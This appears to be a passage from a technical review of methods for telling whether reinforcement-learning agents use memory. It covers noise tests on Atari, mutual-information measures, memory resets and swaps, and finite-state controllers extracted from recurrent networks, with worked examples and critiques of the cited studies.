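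Researchers have to add noise when they test a network to find out what it learned without noise. Hausknecht and Stone did this in a separate 2015 study, with networks produced by simulated evolution, and Machado and colleagues reproduce the results for 61 games. Networks evolved without noise did much worse once mild noise was present, whether it came from no-op starts, random actions or repeated actions. Networks evolved with some noise scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better in the noisy ones. The networks evolved without noise had apparently relied on exact repetition, although unfamiliar situations could explain part of their decline.

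Adding noise during training can turn a solution that does not use the screen into one that does. Ecoffet and colleagues used the fixed series of actions they had found as demonstrations to train networks in 11 difficult games, with sticky actions as the noise. In seven of the games, the networks scored higher than the original series had without noise. The score rose from 24,758 to 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge, but fell from 13,385 to 7,588 in Gravitar. The original series did not use the screen by construction, so testing the final networks gives no information about the solutions they learned from.

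In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde object to removing noise during training. They argue that training and test conditions should match, as they usually do in realistic tasks. When they retrained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with sticky actions, its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the human world record. But they also gave the agent all 18 joystick actions and removed the signal that it had lost a life, so it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to noise.

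### Current Atari practice

Researchers still use both deterministic and noisy versions of the games. Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists two standard versions of each. The "NoFrameskip-v4" version, which the documentation calls the most popular, has a repeat probability of zero. The v5 version follows the recommendations of Machado and colleagues and has a repeat probability of 0.25. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) reports that most implementations still default to up to 30 random no-ops.

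Recent papers vary in the same way. *ANO* (2026) lists up to 30 no-ops among its standard settings but doesn't list a repeat probability. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) uses both no-ops and sticky actions. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) tests agents on 57 games with sticky actions, but reports its Bowling results under the v4 name, which normally means a game without sticky actions. A reader therefore can't always tell from an environment's name whether memorizing a series of actions would have worked there.

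### Measuring information from the past

Noise tests can show that an agent responds to what is on the screen, but not that it remembers anything. In *Memory Lens*, Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016) tried to measure memory directly from recordings of an agent's behaviour. Their method treats the agent as a black box, so in principle it would also work on people or animals.

It uses mutual information, which is how much, on average, knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent goes left and right equally often, and a light always indicates which way it will go, the light provides one bit of information about the action. Conditional mutual information, written $I(a; b \mid c)$, is the information that $b$ provides about $a$ to someone who already knows $c$.

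Let $z_t$ stand for everything that happened at step $t$, meaning the observation $o_t$, the action $a_t$ and the reward. Dann and colleagues define

$$M_0 = I(a_t; o_t), \qquad M_i = I(a_t; z_{t-i} \mid o_t, z_{t-i+1}, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

$M_0$ is how much information the current observation gives about the action. $M_1$ is how much the previous step adds, $M_2$ is how much the step before that adds, and so on. If every value from $M_1$ onwards is zero, the earlier steps don't help to predict the action once the current observation is known.

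The agents that saw green and red lights show how the measure works. Suppose each light is green or red at random. The table gives the results in bits, first for records that combine all the steps of a long episode and then for records of one particular step, such as the tenth, from many episodes:

| Policy | $M_0$, all steps | $M_1$, all steps | $M_0$, one step | $M_1$, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
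| Left on green, right on red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate left and right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch direction on red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent that switches on red uses the light at every step, yet its $M_0$ is zero. You can't tell from a red light alone which way the agent will go, because that also depends on which way it was going before. A low $M_0$ is therefore not evidence that an agent ignores what it sees.

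The measure gives the same values for the blind alternating agent and the memory-using one when the records from all steps are pooled. It distinguishes them only when each step is analysed separately. The alternating agent always goes left after right, so in the pooled records its previous action predicts its next one. But at any given step, such as the tenth, it takes the same action in every episode, so knowing its past can't reduce uncertainty about that action.

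### A lower bound on memory

Dann and colleagues prove that the measure gives a minimum for how much an agent must remember. They imagine a memory that can be in one of $K$ states and changes at each step according to what has just happened. The memory capacity $C$ of a policy is the smallest $K$ with which some agent could carry it out. For any time step $t$,

$$M_1 + M_2 + \dots + M_{t-1} \leq \log_2 C$$

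The sum is the total information the past provides about the current action beyond what the current observation provides. The agent can use the past only through its memory, so its memory must contain at least that much information. A memory with $K$ states can hold at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which gives the bound. For example, the agent that switches on red has a sum of one bit, so it needs at least two memory states.

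The bound is often far below the true capacity because it considers only one action at a time. A choice between two actions can depend on at most one bit of information, so the bound can never show that an agent with two actions needs more than two memory states. The agent that counts red lights until the first green one, and then goes right that many times, needs unlimited memory, but each of its actions is a choice between left and right. Similarly, the bound can't show that an agent that uses all 18 Atari actions needs more than 18 memory states.

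Dann and colleagues' definition also gives the agent the time step without requiring it to be stored in memory. A blind policy therefore needs only one memory state, even if it performs a thousand actions with no repeating pattern. This fits the definition of a memory-using policy as one that depends on earlier observations. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar convention, calling a policy "Markov" if its action depends only on the current observation. A Markov policy can still use a different rule at each time step, while a "stationary" policy must use the same rule throughout.

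In their experiment, though, Dann and colleagues combined records from all time steps. In the combined data, the alternating agent appears to use one bit of memory, although it has only one memory state, for which the bound allows zero bits. The bound still holds for combined records if the agent's rule doesn't change over time, but then the agent's memory has to include any clock it uses. The measurements may therefore show a lot of memory use for a blind policy that the theory counts as using none.

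If a deterministic game never repeats a frame, combining the steps causes the opposite error. The current frame then determines the action completely, so the measure gives zero for every earlier step and the agent looks reactive, whatever its network does.

### The measurements on 49 Atari games

Dann and colleagues applied their method to DQN policies trained for 50 million steps on each of 49 Atari games. They recorded 10,000 games from each policy, with up to 10,000 steps per game. The policies chose a random action 5% of the time, so the recorded games were not all identical.

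Each network's choice could depend only on the last four frames, so $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ show whether it used the older frames among those four. They don't show whether a network carried information forward in a hidden state. The networks also couldn't count steps, so combining the time steps caused no problem here, but doing so could give misleading results for a recurrent network.

Dann and colleagues report that memory use differs sharply across the games. They present the results as bar charts and don't discuss individual games or explain why one policy would use older frames more than another. They also show no values for $M_4$, which would have been a useful check because it should be zero in every game, since the networks never received that frame.

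The main difficulty is that the method depends on repetition. To test whether the previous frame matters, it must compare moments with the same current frame but different previous ones. Atari games produce only a tiny share of the more than $10^{16{,}000}$ possible frames of 84 by 84 pixels in 256 shades of grey, but exact repeats become rarer with each additional step that has to match. For $M_3$, the moments must match in the current frame and in everything that happened during the two steps before it.

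When a frame repeats only a few times, chance can look like memory. Suppose a frame occurs ten times and the agent picks a direction at random each time, going left six times and right four times. If a different frame comes before it each time, the previous frame appears to predict the action perfectly. A simple count would then show nearly one bit of memory in an agent that has none.

To guard against this, Dann and colleagues replaced each recorded action with a random draw from the policy's overall mix of actions and recalculated the measure. They did this 100 times and reported the original value only if it was at least as high as the 95th-lowest of the 100 results. In the coin example, the replacement actions would usually give about the same false result, so the original wouldn't stand out.

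But drawing actions from the overall mix also removes their connection to the current frame, so the test compares the policy with an agent that ignores everything, when it should use one that reacts only to the current frame. Swapping actions only between moments that share the same current frame would be better. Unpredictable actions tend to inflate the measure more than predictable ones, so the test probably misses real memory use more often than it falsely detects it. Even if the test worked as intended, around seven of the 147 results for earlier frames would pass by chance.

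Some differences between policies will be missing from almost any set of recordings. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) describes two policies that respond identically to every history except one, in which the agent has gone left at every step so far. The first policy then goes left again and the second goes right. Running the two policies would reveal the difference at once. But a researcher might only be able to check how each would respond to histories recorded from an agent that moves left or right at random. In 30-step episodes, the history that distinguishes the policies would occur about once in 500 million episodes.

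### Later measures

Some recent work uses the same kind of information to design memory. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026), which concerns robots that act on camera images, starts from the information that an expert's history provides about its next action beyond the current observation. A good memory $m$ keeps all of this information, so that

$$I(a_t; h_t \mid o_t, m_t) = 0$$

where $h_t$ is the full history rather than a hidden state. Training a network to predict the expert's actions pushes the memory towards this goal without any need to count identical frames. The same idea could provide a test for trained agents. A researcher could train one network to predict the agent's actions from the current frame and another to predict them from the whole history, then compare their errors. The result would depend on how well both networks had learned.

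*PlugMem* (2026) measures whether a piece of stored text helps an agent built on a language model. It compares the probability of the correct action $a^*$ with and without the memory:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(a^* \mid s, m)}{P(a^* \mid s)}$$

If the memory raises this probability from 20% to 80%, the result is 2 bits. If the memory lowers it from 50% to 25%, the result is −1 bit. Unlike the measures in *Memory Lens*, this one can be negative, so it can show that a memory misled the agent. But it requires running the agent with its memory removed, so observing the agent's behaviour is not enough.

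Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, measure how far back a policy looks. They need access to the network, because they calculate how much its outputs would change if an earlier observation changed slightly. For a window of $T$ steps, they define

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\sum_t w_t (T - t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $w_t$ is the average sensitivity of the later outputs in the window to the observation at step $t$. The result is meant to be an average look-back in steps. They tested it on Cart Pole, where the current observation is enough, and on tasks in which the agent has to repeat what it observed a certain number of steps ago. The four networks were a GRU, an LSTM, which is another common recurrent design, and two designs for long sequences called LEM and LinOSS:

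| Network | Cart Pole | Repeat from 1 step ago | Repeat from 10 steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1.9 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| LSTM | 9.6 | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| LEM | 9.9 | 10.6 | 16.6 |
| LinOSS | 12.4 | 11.1 | 16.7 |

Every network has a longer measured look-back when it must repeat the observation from 10 steps ago than from one step ago, but all the values are too high, especially for the one-step task. LinOSS has a longer measured look-back on Cart Pole, which requires no memory, than on the one-step task. The GRU and LEM networks did the one-step task almost perfectly, yet their measured look-backs on it are 8.4 and 10.6 steps.

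Part of the error may come from the formula, which counts the distance from each observation to the end of the window even when the output it affected came earlier. Suppose a policy always repeats the previous observation and the window has 32 steps. The formula then gives

$$\frac{31}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{31}} \approx 7.7$$

although the policy looks back only one step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues interpret the value of about 10 for the LSTM on Cart Pole as real dependence on older observations. But the same network did best there when they let it use only the current observation.

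For agents whose networks are inaccessible, they suggest training a small LEM network on the same task and measuring that instead. Their results suggest this wouldn't work. The GRU and LEM networks both played Cart Pole almost perfectly, but their measured look-backs were 1.9 and 9.9 steps, so a substitute network's look-back can differ greatly from the original's even when both do the task equally well.

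## Cutting off the memory or the observations

Researchers with access to a trained network can erase its hidden state in the middle of an episode, or feed it frames that don't come from the game it is playing. Either change can produce a combination of hidden state and observation that never occurs in ordinary play, so it can fill a cell of the transition table that recordings leave blank. These tests act on the network itself, whereas sticky actions disturb the game and functional pruning alters an extracted machine.

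### What each cut should do

A reset replaces the old hidden state with $h_0$, the one from which every episode starts, which is usually a list of zeros. Observation replacement keeps the old hidden state and substitutes another observation $o'$:

$$\text{reset: } h_t = \delta(h_0, o_t) \qquad\qquad \text{replacement: } h_t = \delta(h_{t-1}, o')$$

The three kinds of policy should respond differently:

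| Policy | Actions after a reset | Actions after replacing observations |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Same | Different |
| Open-loop | Different | Same |
| Memory-using | Different | Different |

Resetting the hidden state doesn't affect a reactive agent, because it doesn't need anything from earlier steps. An open-loop agent restarts its sequence from the first action after a reset, so its actions come at the wrong times in the game, but it performs the same actions whatever is on the screen. A memory-using agent needs both its hidden state and its observations. An agent that always repeats one action needs neither, so it behaves the same when either is cut off.

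If cutting off the memory or the observations leaves the agent's actions the same, that result is informative only if the researcher has tried it at many moments. For example, if an agent alternates between left and right, half of all memory resets will change nothing because the agent is already in its starting state. Some observations don't matter even to a memory-using agent. The best policy in the Tracker environment, for instance, ignores the noise between informative steps.

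The result also depends on how long the cut lasts. Suppose a Pong network remembers only where the ball was one frame ago. A single reset barely affects its play, because the next frame restores everything it needs. A stricter test resets the hidden state before every step, so that each action can depend only on the current observation. If the network's actions stay the same, it was already reactive in those situations. A test that replaces observations also has to do so for long enough, since a memory-using agent may rely on what it remembers during a short gap.

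### A counter also fails a reset

Resetting an agent's memory can't distinguish an agent that counts its steps from one that remembers what it saw. For example, suppose one agent alternates between left and right, another switches direction at every red light, and both start by facing left. If a researcher resets either agent while it is facing right, then for the rest of the episode it will do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. But if the researcher replaces some of the red lights with green ones, only the second agent changes its behaviour.

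Using both cuts still misclassifies one kind of policy. The agent that reverses its response to the lights at even-numbered steps fails both tests, although the lights it saw earlier don't affect its current action.

Researchers can solve this problem by replacing the agent's hidden state with one from the same time step of another episode, so an agent that only counts steps receives the count it already had. An agent's actions change only if its hidden state contains information about earlier observations that affects what it does. Of the agents described here, only the one that switches on red lights would respond to this swap.

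In a deterministic game, the network has the same hidden state at a given step in every episode, so swapping hidden states between episodes changes nothing. To get a different hidden state, the researcher has to change what the network saw earlier, for example by feeding it altered frames for a while before returning to the original ones.

### States the network has never met

Even a reactive network could fail a memory-reset test simply because the reset gives it an unfamiliar input. In ordinary play, the initial memory state occurs only with the opening frames of a game. Resetting the memory mid-game pairs that state with a later frame, a combination the network may never have encountered in training.

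One way to reduce this risk is to change the memory only slightly. Greydanus and colleagues did this with their Atari agents, whose LSTM layer had 256 units. An LSTM keeps its longer-term memory in a separate list of numbers called the cell state. The researchers shrank these numbers by 1% and measured how much the agent's preferences among actions changed.

In Pong and Breakout, the change had the greatest effect just before the ball reached the paddle. The pattern in Space Invaders was less clear. Greydanus and colleagues called the results preliminary and pointed out that the agent might be most sensitive at that moment to any disturbance, not just one to its memory. They could have checked this by making an equally small change to the features extracted from the current frame and comparing the two effects over time.

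Even with that check, their test would not show what the memory contained. A network would need its cell state just before the ball arrived whether it had stored the ball's path or counted the steps until arrival. Their saliency map for Pong fits both explanations, since it hardly marked the approaching ball. Replacing the frames from earlier in the rally would help to distinguish them, because this would mislead a network that tracked the ball but not one that counted steps.

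### Hiding the puck

In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) cut off both observations and memory in simulated air hockey. A robot arm defends its goal against a single puck and chooses a new target for its mallet 50 times a second. After the first 100 milliseconds, the simulator hides the puck for up to 400 milliseconds, or 500 in an additional test. The agent still senses its own joints and mallet. It never receives the puck's velocity, so it has to work out the puck's direction from successive positions.

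With the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds, the agent saved 96.0% of 225 shots. When Fan and Obst erased its recurrent state at the moment the puck disappeared, it saved only 50.2% of the same shots.

They also designed pairs of shots that would defeat an agent without memory. In each pair, the two pucks arrive at nearly the same point by different paths, disappear, and continue towards opposite sides of the goal. The simulator holds the mallet still until the puck disappears, so when the agent takes control, its observation and the time step are the same for both shots. A reactive agent, a blind agent and an agent that combines a clock with its current observation would each have to start defending the same way against both shots.

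These pairs provide evidence of memory without altering the network. In a later test, 180 of the 225 shots came in pairs. Fan and Obst had trained 20 smaller recurrent networks of a new design to imitate the original agent, and each saved all 180 at every blackout length. Erasing the original agent's state adds information about where it keeps its memory. The size of the fall is also plausible, since a defender that forgot the puck's direction and always chose the same side would save about half of the paired shots.

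Part of the drop could still come from an unfamiliar input. Every episode begins with a visible puck, so the agent had probably never encountered its starting memory state with the puck hidden. According to a caption in the paper, erasing the memory state while the puck is visible has no effect, but the program erased it only when a blackout began. It erased nothing in the games without a blackout, so those games can't show whether a reset is harmless when the agent can see the puck.

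A reset also doesn't erase information that an agent stores outside its network. Fan and Obst trained a network without a hidden state that received the last ten puck observations, covering about 200 milliseconds, and the current position of the arm. With the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds, it still saved 94.6% of the paired shots, even though the last observation of the puck had dropped out of its input. They don't know how it did this, but they mention the possibility that it used the state of the robot. Once the mallet has started moving towards the correct side, its position shows which side that was.

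### Another episode's history

In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) used swaps to test two robot-control policies, Mem-0 and BridgeVLA++. In their Put Back task, a robot picks up a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. By then the candidate trays are all empty, so the current image doesn't show where the block came from. The policies keep their history in an explicit store instead of a hidden state, which makes the history easy to replace.

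At a fixed point in an episode, Zhang and colleagues replaced this store with one from an episode in which the block came from a different tray. They left the current input and the rest of the policy's state unchanged. In all 48 continuations for each policy, the robot headed for the tray from the other episode and failed the task. When they instead rebuilt the store from the robot's own history, BridgeVLA++ succeeded 48 times out of 48 and Mem-0 47 times, so replacing the store did little harm by itself. The 48 continuations aren't independent tests, because they came from only 24 pairs of episodes for BridgeVLA++ and 12 for Mem-0, but every pair gave the same result.

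In a separate test with its store emptied, Mem-0 succeeded in only 5 of 24 cases after an early cut and 6 of 24 after a later one. This result alone shows only that the policy needed something in the store, or that an empty store confused it. The swap shows what the policy used the store for. Confusion from an unfamiliar memory might make the robot miss the right tray, but it wouldn't explain why the robot chose the other episode's tray every time.

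The effect was sometimes delayed. After an early swap, the robot's immediate movements didn't favour either tray, but every continuation later went to the tray in the inserted history. A researcher who compared only the next few actions would have concluded that the memory had no influence.

Swaps can also separate the effects of changes in memory from those of changes in the agent's surroundings. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied a simulated drone that avoids other aircraft and is sometimes controlled by a supervisor. When the supervisor hands control back, the drone's position and hidden state both differ from what they would have been without the takeover, and either difference could cause a later collision.

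To isolate the hidden state, Conrad and colleagues ran the same episode with and without a 20-step interruption. They then inserted the memory from the interrupted run into the uninterrupted one, without moving the drone or changing its observation. The rate of later collisions rose by 4.6%. Both memories came from the same time step, so a step counter can't explain the difference. But resetting the memory when the drone regained control caused more collisions than leaving the disturbed memory in place. The disturbed memory apparently still contained useful information, although the drone may also have responded badly to an empty memory in mid-flight, a combination unfamiliar to it.

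They also measured how long differences in memory last. When they started the network from each of the two memories and fed it identical observations, the hidden states gradually became more alike. In simulated flights the hidden states converged much less, because different actions led to different observations, which changed the memory again. The first actions after a cut therefore show the direct effect of memory, while the final score also includes the consequences of those actions.

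### When the action changes but the choice does not

A swap that changes an agent's action proves that the action depends on memory, but the dependence may be useless. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by building pairs of histories that ended in exactly the same current input. They gave Mem-0 each history in turn, used the same random numbers both times, and compared the movements it chose:

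| Measure | Put Back | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the movement changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Average size of the change | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Pairs correct in both directions with every random seed | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

In the Swap task, the robot exchanges two identical blocks among three trays, and the history determines which tray it should use next. Mem-0 moved slightly differently under the two histories but chose the same tray for both, so it was right exactly half the time. The average change in movement was about as large as in Put Back, where the memory did often lead to the right tray. The size of a change in action is therefore a poor measure of whether the memory is useful.

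Memory still mattered for the Swap task as a whole. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues emptied the store during 36 Swap episodes, let the robot continue for a while, and then restored all, part or none of what they had removed. The robot succeeded in 6 episodes with nothing restored, and in 20 whether they restored the whole store or only one 4,096-byte component, which they call the anchor. Without any interference it succeeded in 26. By the time of the restoration, new observations had refilled everything except the anchor, so the anchor was the only part still missing, which emptying the store alone could not have shown.

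Random variation can hide these effects. On a real two-armed robot, changing the random seed moved the joints about nine times as much as changing the history did, so a comparison that used a different seed for each history would mostly have measured the effect of the seed.

### Wiping memory in long runs

Erasing memory can also improve an agent's performance. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested agents with scrambled controls in a maze whose walls they couldn't see. On each attempt, the agent had to reach three goals in order. The agents had trained on single attempts of up to 500 steps, but in the test they repeated the same maze for 4,000 steps, either keeping their memory between attempts or having it erased at the start of each one.

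The agents stored their pasts in different ways. One was a GRU with an ordinary hidden state, and another was a transformer that kept every step. Memo added a new summary after roughly every 32 steps and kept all the old ones. RSM, the design that the paper introduces, kept its most recent steps and a single summary of fixed size, which it rewrote every 32 steps. The table shows how many goals each reached in 500 steps:

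| Agent | First 500 steps: memory kept | First 500 steps: memory wiped | Last 500 steps: memory kept | Last 500 steps: memory wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 25.0 | 21.4 | 26.6 | 22.2 |
| GRU | 17.6 | 14.9 | 19.1 | 15.7 |
| Memo | 19.5 | 21.1 | 1.8 | 22.2 |
| Full-history transformer | 8.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

RSM and the GRU reached about three or four fewer goals when their memory was wiped, but Memo's count rose from 1.8 to 22.2 in the last 500 steps. Memo's actions clearly depended on what it carried between attempts, but that dependence hurt its performance. A test for dependence should therefore look for any change in behaviour, not only a lower score.

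A test can also miss an agent's dependence on memory when the agent's score is already low. At the end of the run, wiping the transformer's memory made almost no difference, but by then it was reaching hardly any goals even with its memory intact. In the first 500 steps, wiping the memory had cut the number of goals it reached by more than half.

These numbers are averages without confidence intervals, and Wang, Xue and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. It also concerns only what an agent carries from one attempt to the next, because even the wiped agents could remember earlier events within each attempt.

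They tested what RSM's summary contained by swapping in summaries from elsewhere in two other tasks. In one, an agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. When given the summary from another room, it went to where the key had been in that other room far more often than it did with its own summary or an empty one. It then opened fewer doors during the rest of the task than an agent whose summary they had cleared once at the same point. In the other task, the agent counts the cards it has seen in each of four categories. When given the summary from another game, its answers matched that game's counts until it next rewrote the summary.

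Wang, Xue and colleagues could also work out the key's position from the summary with a simple linear formula. This shows that the summary contained the position, but not that the agent used it. As another test of whether it did, they stopped the network from reading the summary when choosing actions. In the dark room, the agent then did only as well as one trained without a summary. Blocking access leaves the memory intact, so it can separate a failure to store something from a failure to use it.

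### Training another agent without memory

Many papers compare a recurrent agent with a separately trained agent that has no memory. This comparison tests whether the task requires memory, but doesn't show whether the recurrent agent uses it. If the agent without memory performs just as well, the task doesn't require memory, but the recurrent agent may still use it. If the agent without memory performs worse, the task may require memory, or its training may have gone badly.

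In air hockey, the performance of agents without memory varied with the training method. With the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds, Fan and Obst's best memoryless agent trained by reinforcement learning saved 33.3% of shots, compared with 96.9% for the recurrent agent. Memoryless networks trained to imitate the recurrent agent saved 44.4% on average in the later test. Neither memoryless result is a good estimate of the effect of removing the recurrent agent's own state, which lowered its save rate by 45.8 percentage points to 50.2%.

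Training settings can determine whether recurrent agents do better than agents without recurrence. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to collect keys and open doors across many rooms. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) reports that recurrent agents did worse in this game when the discount factor, which determines how much distant rewards count, was 0.99, but better when it was 0.999. Since the game was the same in both comparisons, neither result alone shows whether memory helps in this game, let alone whether a particular recurrent agent uses its memory.

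The clearest difference between retraining and resetting comes from the maze. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained a version of RSM that could use only its most recent steps, up to 32 of them, with no summary carried forward. It reached 74% of the goals in a single attempt, against 80% for the full version, so the task is largely solvable without long-term memory. But when they cleared the full version's summary every 32 steps in the long maze runs, it did much worse than the version trained without one. The full agent had learned to rely on its summary and could not switch to the strategy the other agent had learned.

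## Gridworlds and other tasks built to need memory, or not

In a gridworld, an agent moves between the squares of a small board, and the designer decides what the agent can see from each square. The designer can therefore build a task that needs memory and a nearly identical one that doesn't.

### One corridor, three tasks

Suppose a corridor one square wide ends in a junction, where the agent turns left or right. A reward lies on one side, and the episode ends when the agent turns. The agent can see only its own square and any sign on it. The table gives the best success rate that each kind of policy can reach in three versions of the task:

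| Version | Reactive | Open-loop | Memory-using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward always on the left, no sign | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward on a random side, sign at the junction | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Reward on a random side, sign at the start | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In a T-maze where the reward is always on the left, an agent can walk forward a fixed number of steps and then turn, or it can walk until it sees the junction. Both strategies get the same score, as in deterministic Pong. Making the corridor one square longer would distinguish them, because the agent that counts steps would turn too early and hit a wall.

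When the sign stands at the start, the junction looks the same whichever way the sign pointed. Here is a machine that solves this version. The agent walks forward in states FL and FR, turns left in L and turns right in R:

| Old state | Sign left | Sign right | Corridor | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL | FL | FR | FL | L |
| FR | FL | FR | FR | R |

L and R need no rows because the episode ends there. FL and FR have the same action, but they can't merge because they lead to different turns at the junction. The difference between them is the one bit the agent has to remember along the corridor.

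Two runs with different signs reach the junction at the same step and with the same observation, yet a successful agent turns left in one and right in the other. Repeating a single run of an Atari game can never provide such a pair. The corridor's designer can create one by randomizing the sign, because the designer knows what the agent must remember. In Pong, nobody knows in advance what an agent would need to remember, if anything. Sticky actions make the game vary, but they don't change one particular piece of information while holding the rest constant.

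### Position as memory

Solving the version with the sign at the start doesn't prove that an agent has internal memory if it can store the information somewhere else. Suppose the corridor is two squares wide and the agent can see which lane it is in. It starts in the right lane, and the sign is visible from both squares at the start. This reactive policy always finds the reward:

| Current observation | Action |
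|---|---|
| Sign left, right lane | Step into the left lane |
| Sign left, left lane | Walk forward |
| Sign right, right lane | Walk forward |
| No sign, before the junction | Walk forward |
| Junction, left lane | Turn left |
| Junction, right lane | Turn right |

The agent's lane records which way the sign pointed. The agent's final turn depends on the sign only because an earlier action changed what it sees now. Resetting its hidden state would have no effect, but moving the agent to a random lane halfway along would reduce its success rate to 50%. An agent that remembered the sign internally would still succeed every time after being moved. In Fan and Obst's air hockey, the mallet's position may have stored information in the same way.

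An agent's arrival time can also store the sign's direction. Suppose an agent that counts its steps in the narrow corridor can also wait. It waits for one step if the sign points left and leaves immediately if it points right. At the junction, it turns left if it is one step late and right otherwise. It always finds the reward, even though its hidden state contains only a count, which would be the same whatever the sign showed.

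A designer can prevent both tricks by giving the agent's actions no effect until the final choice. An early example is the memory-length task in bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic tests that DeepMind released in 2019. The agent sees a random cue at the first step and has to choose the matching action at the last one, and the tester varies the number of steps in between.

### Controllers from trained networks

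For larger grid problems, researchers often extract a finite-state controller from a network. The controller's action depends on both the current memory node and the current observation, whereas a Moore machine's action depends only on its state. A reactive policy therefore needs only one node, however many actions it uses. The number of nodes is a better guide to memory than the number of Moore states, although a controller can still use nodes to count steps.

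Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extracted controllers by bottleneck insertion. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the formal model of a partially observable task. They had an exact model of each task, so a verification program could calculate a controller's performance without playing any test games. If it was too low, they either allowed the controller more nodes or trained the network further, depending on how close to random the network's choices were in critical situations.

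Carr and colleagues use an introductory example to show why a policy may need memory. Its three starting states all look blue to the agent, and always going up reaches the goal from only one of them. A controller with two nodes goes up, then down, then up again, and reaches the goal reliably. But the agent sees blue at every step before the end, so this controller only alternates between two actions, which makes it open-loop by this report's definitions.

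These are some of their results. Maze and Grid results are expected costs, so lower is better, and Navigation results are probabilities of reaching a target without hitting an obstacle:

| Task | States of the task | Possible observations | Nodes | Result | Best result from a standard solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1) | 11 | 7 | 2 | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Maze(5) | 23 | 7 | 3 | 13.29 | 12.04 |
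| Maze(10) | 38 | 7 | 5 | 23.02 | None |
| Grid(3) | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2.90 | 2.88 |
| Grid(5) | 25 | 2 | 9 | 5.91 | 5.42 |
| Grid(25) | 625 | 2 | 16 | 35.32 | None |
| Navigation(4) | 256 | 256 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Navigation(20) | 160,000 | 256 | 9 | 0.98 | None |

Carr and colleagues' extracted controllers had costs about 10% higher than the best solver's in Maze(5) and about 9% higher in Grid(5), although the paper describes them as within 2% of the optimum. More nodes did not always lower the cost. In Maze(10), an earlier method with hand-designed memory used 11 nodes and had a cost of 100.21, over four times that of the five-node extracted controller.

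The paper doesn't explain what the nodes in these controllers recorded. The Grid tasks have only two observations. If one of them marks the goal, as seems likely, all the other squares look alike and the agent has nothing to remember except its own moves. The 16-node controller for Grid(25) would then be closer to open-loop than to memory-using.

These networks are also weak evidence about what reinforcement learning produces, because Carr and colleagues trained them without it, on data generated using a policy that could see the full state of the task. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning, then extracted controllers from them in two ways.

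Alergia, an existing algorithm, arranges recorded histories in a tree and merges those after which the network's behaviour is not statistically different. The researchers' own method, SIG, trains a second network to imitate the first while limiting its memory to a set number of nodes. Higher values are better in all these tasks:

| Task | Original network | Alergia controller | Alergia nodes | SIG controller | SIG nodes |
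|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 20 | 8.54 | 3 |
| rocks-16 | −48.17 | −51.49 | 6 | −48.70 | 3 |
| intercept-16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.99 | 3 |
| evade-n17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.84 | 3 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 5 | 0.58 | 3 |

The SIG controllers have three nodes because Hudák and colleagues set three as the maximum. In the maze, 3-node and 20-node controllers extracted from the same networks performed almost equally well. The number of nodes therefore reflects the extraction method more than the original network's memory.

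SIG also favours solutions with little memory. The imitating network is larger than the original so that it can reproduce as much as possible without memory, and training randomly switches off part of its recurrent layer so that it doesn't rely too much on memory. SIG estimates how much memory is enough to get roughly the same score. Setting the maximum number of nodes to one would test whether a reactive policy is enough.

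Unlike a table built from recorded play, a SIG controller has an entry for every combination of node and observation, because Hudák and colleagues run the imitating network on all of them. In evade-n17, three nodes and about 158,000 observations give about 474,000 combinations. But where the original network's recorded runs contain no example, the entry is only the imitating network's extrapolation.

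One of their harder tests does suggest that a network was using more memory than a small controller can hold. In avoid-large, a single policy has to perform well in 7,056 versions of a task without being told which one it is in. As the original network improved, SIG controllers with up to ten nodes fell further behind it. When Hudák and colleagues replaced the nodes with an ordinary continuous hidden state, the imitating network performed as well as the original, so the limit on memory caused the gap. Again, they don't report what the nodes recorded.

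### The same game with and without hidden information

POPGym Arcade, Wang and colleagues' set of Atari-like games, applies the idea of paired corridors to more complicated tasks. Each game has an internal state, such as the positions of the mines in MineSweeper, and the program draws either a complete or an incomplete picture of it. Both versions have the same rules, image size and five actions, so one network can play both, and a tester can switch between them during an episode. Starts and outcomes vary at random, unlike in deterministic Atari games.

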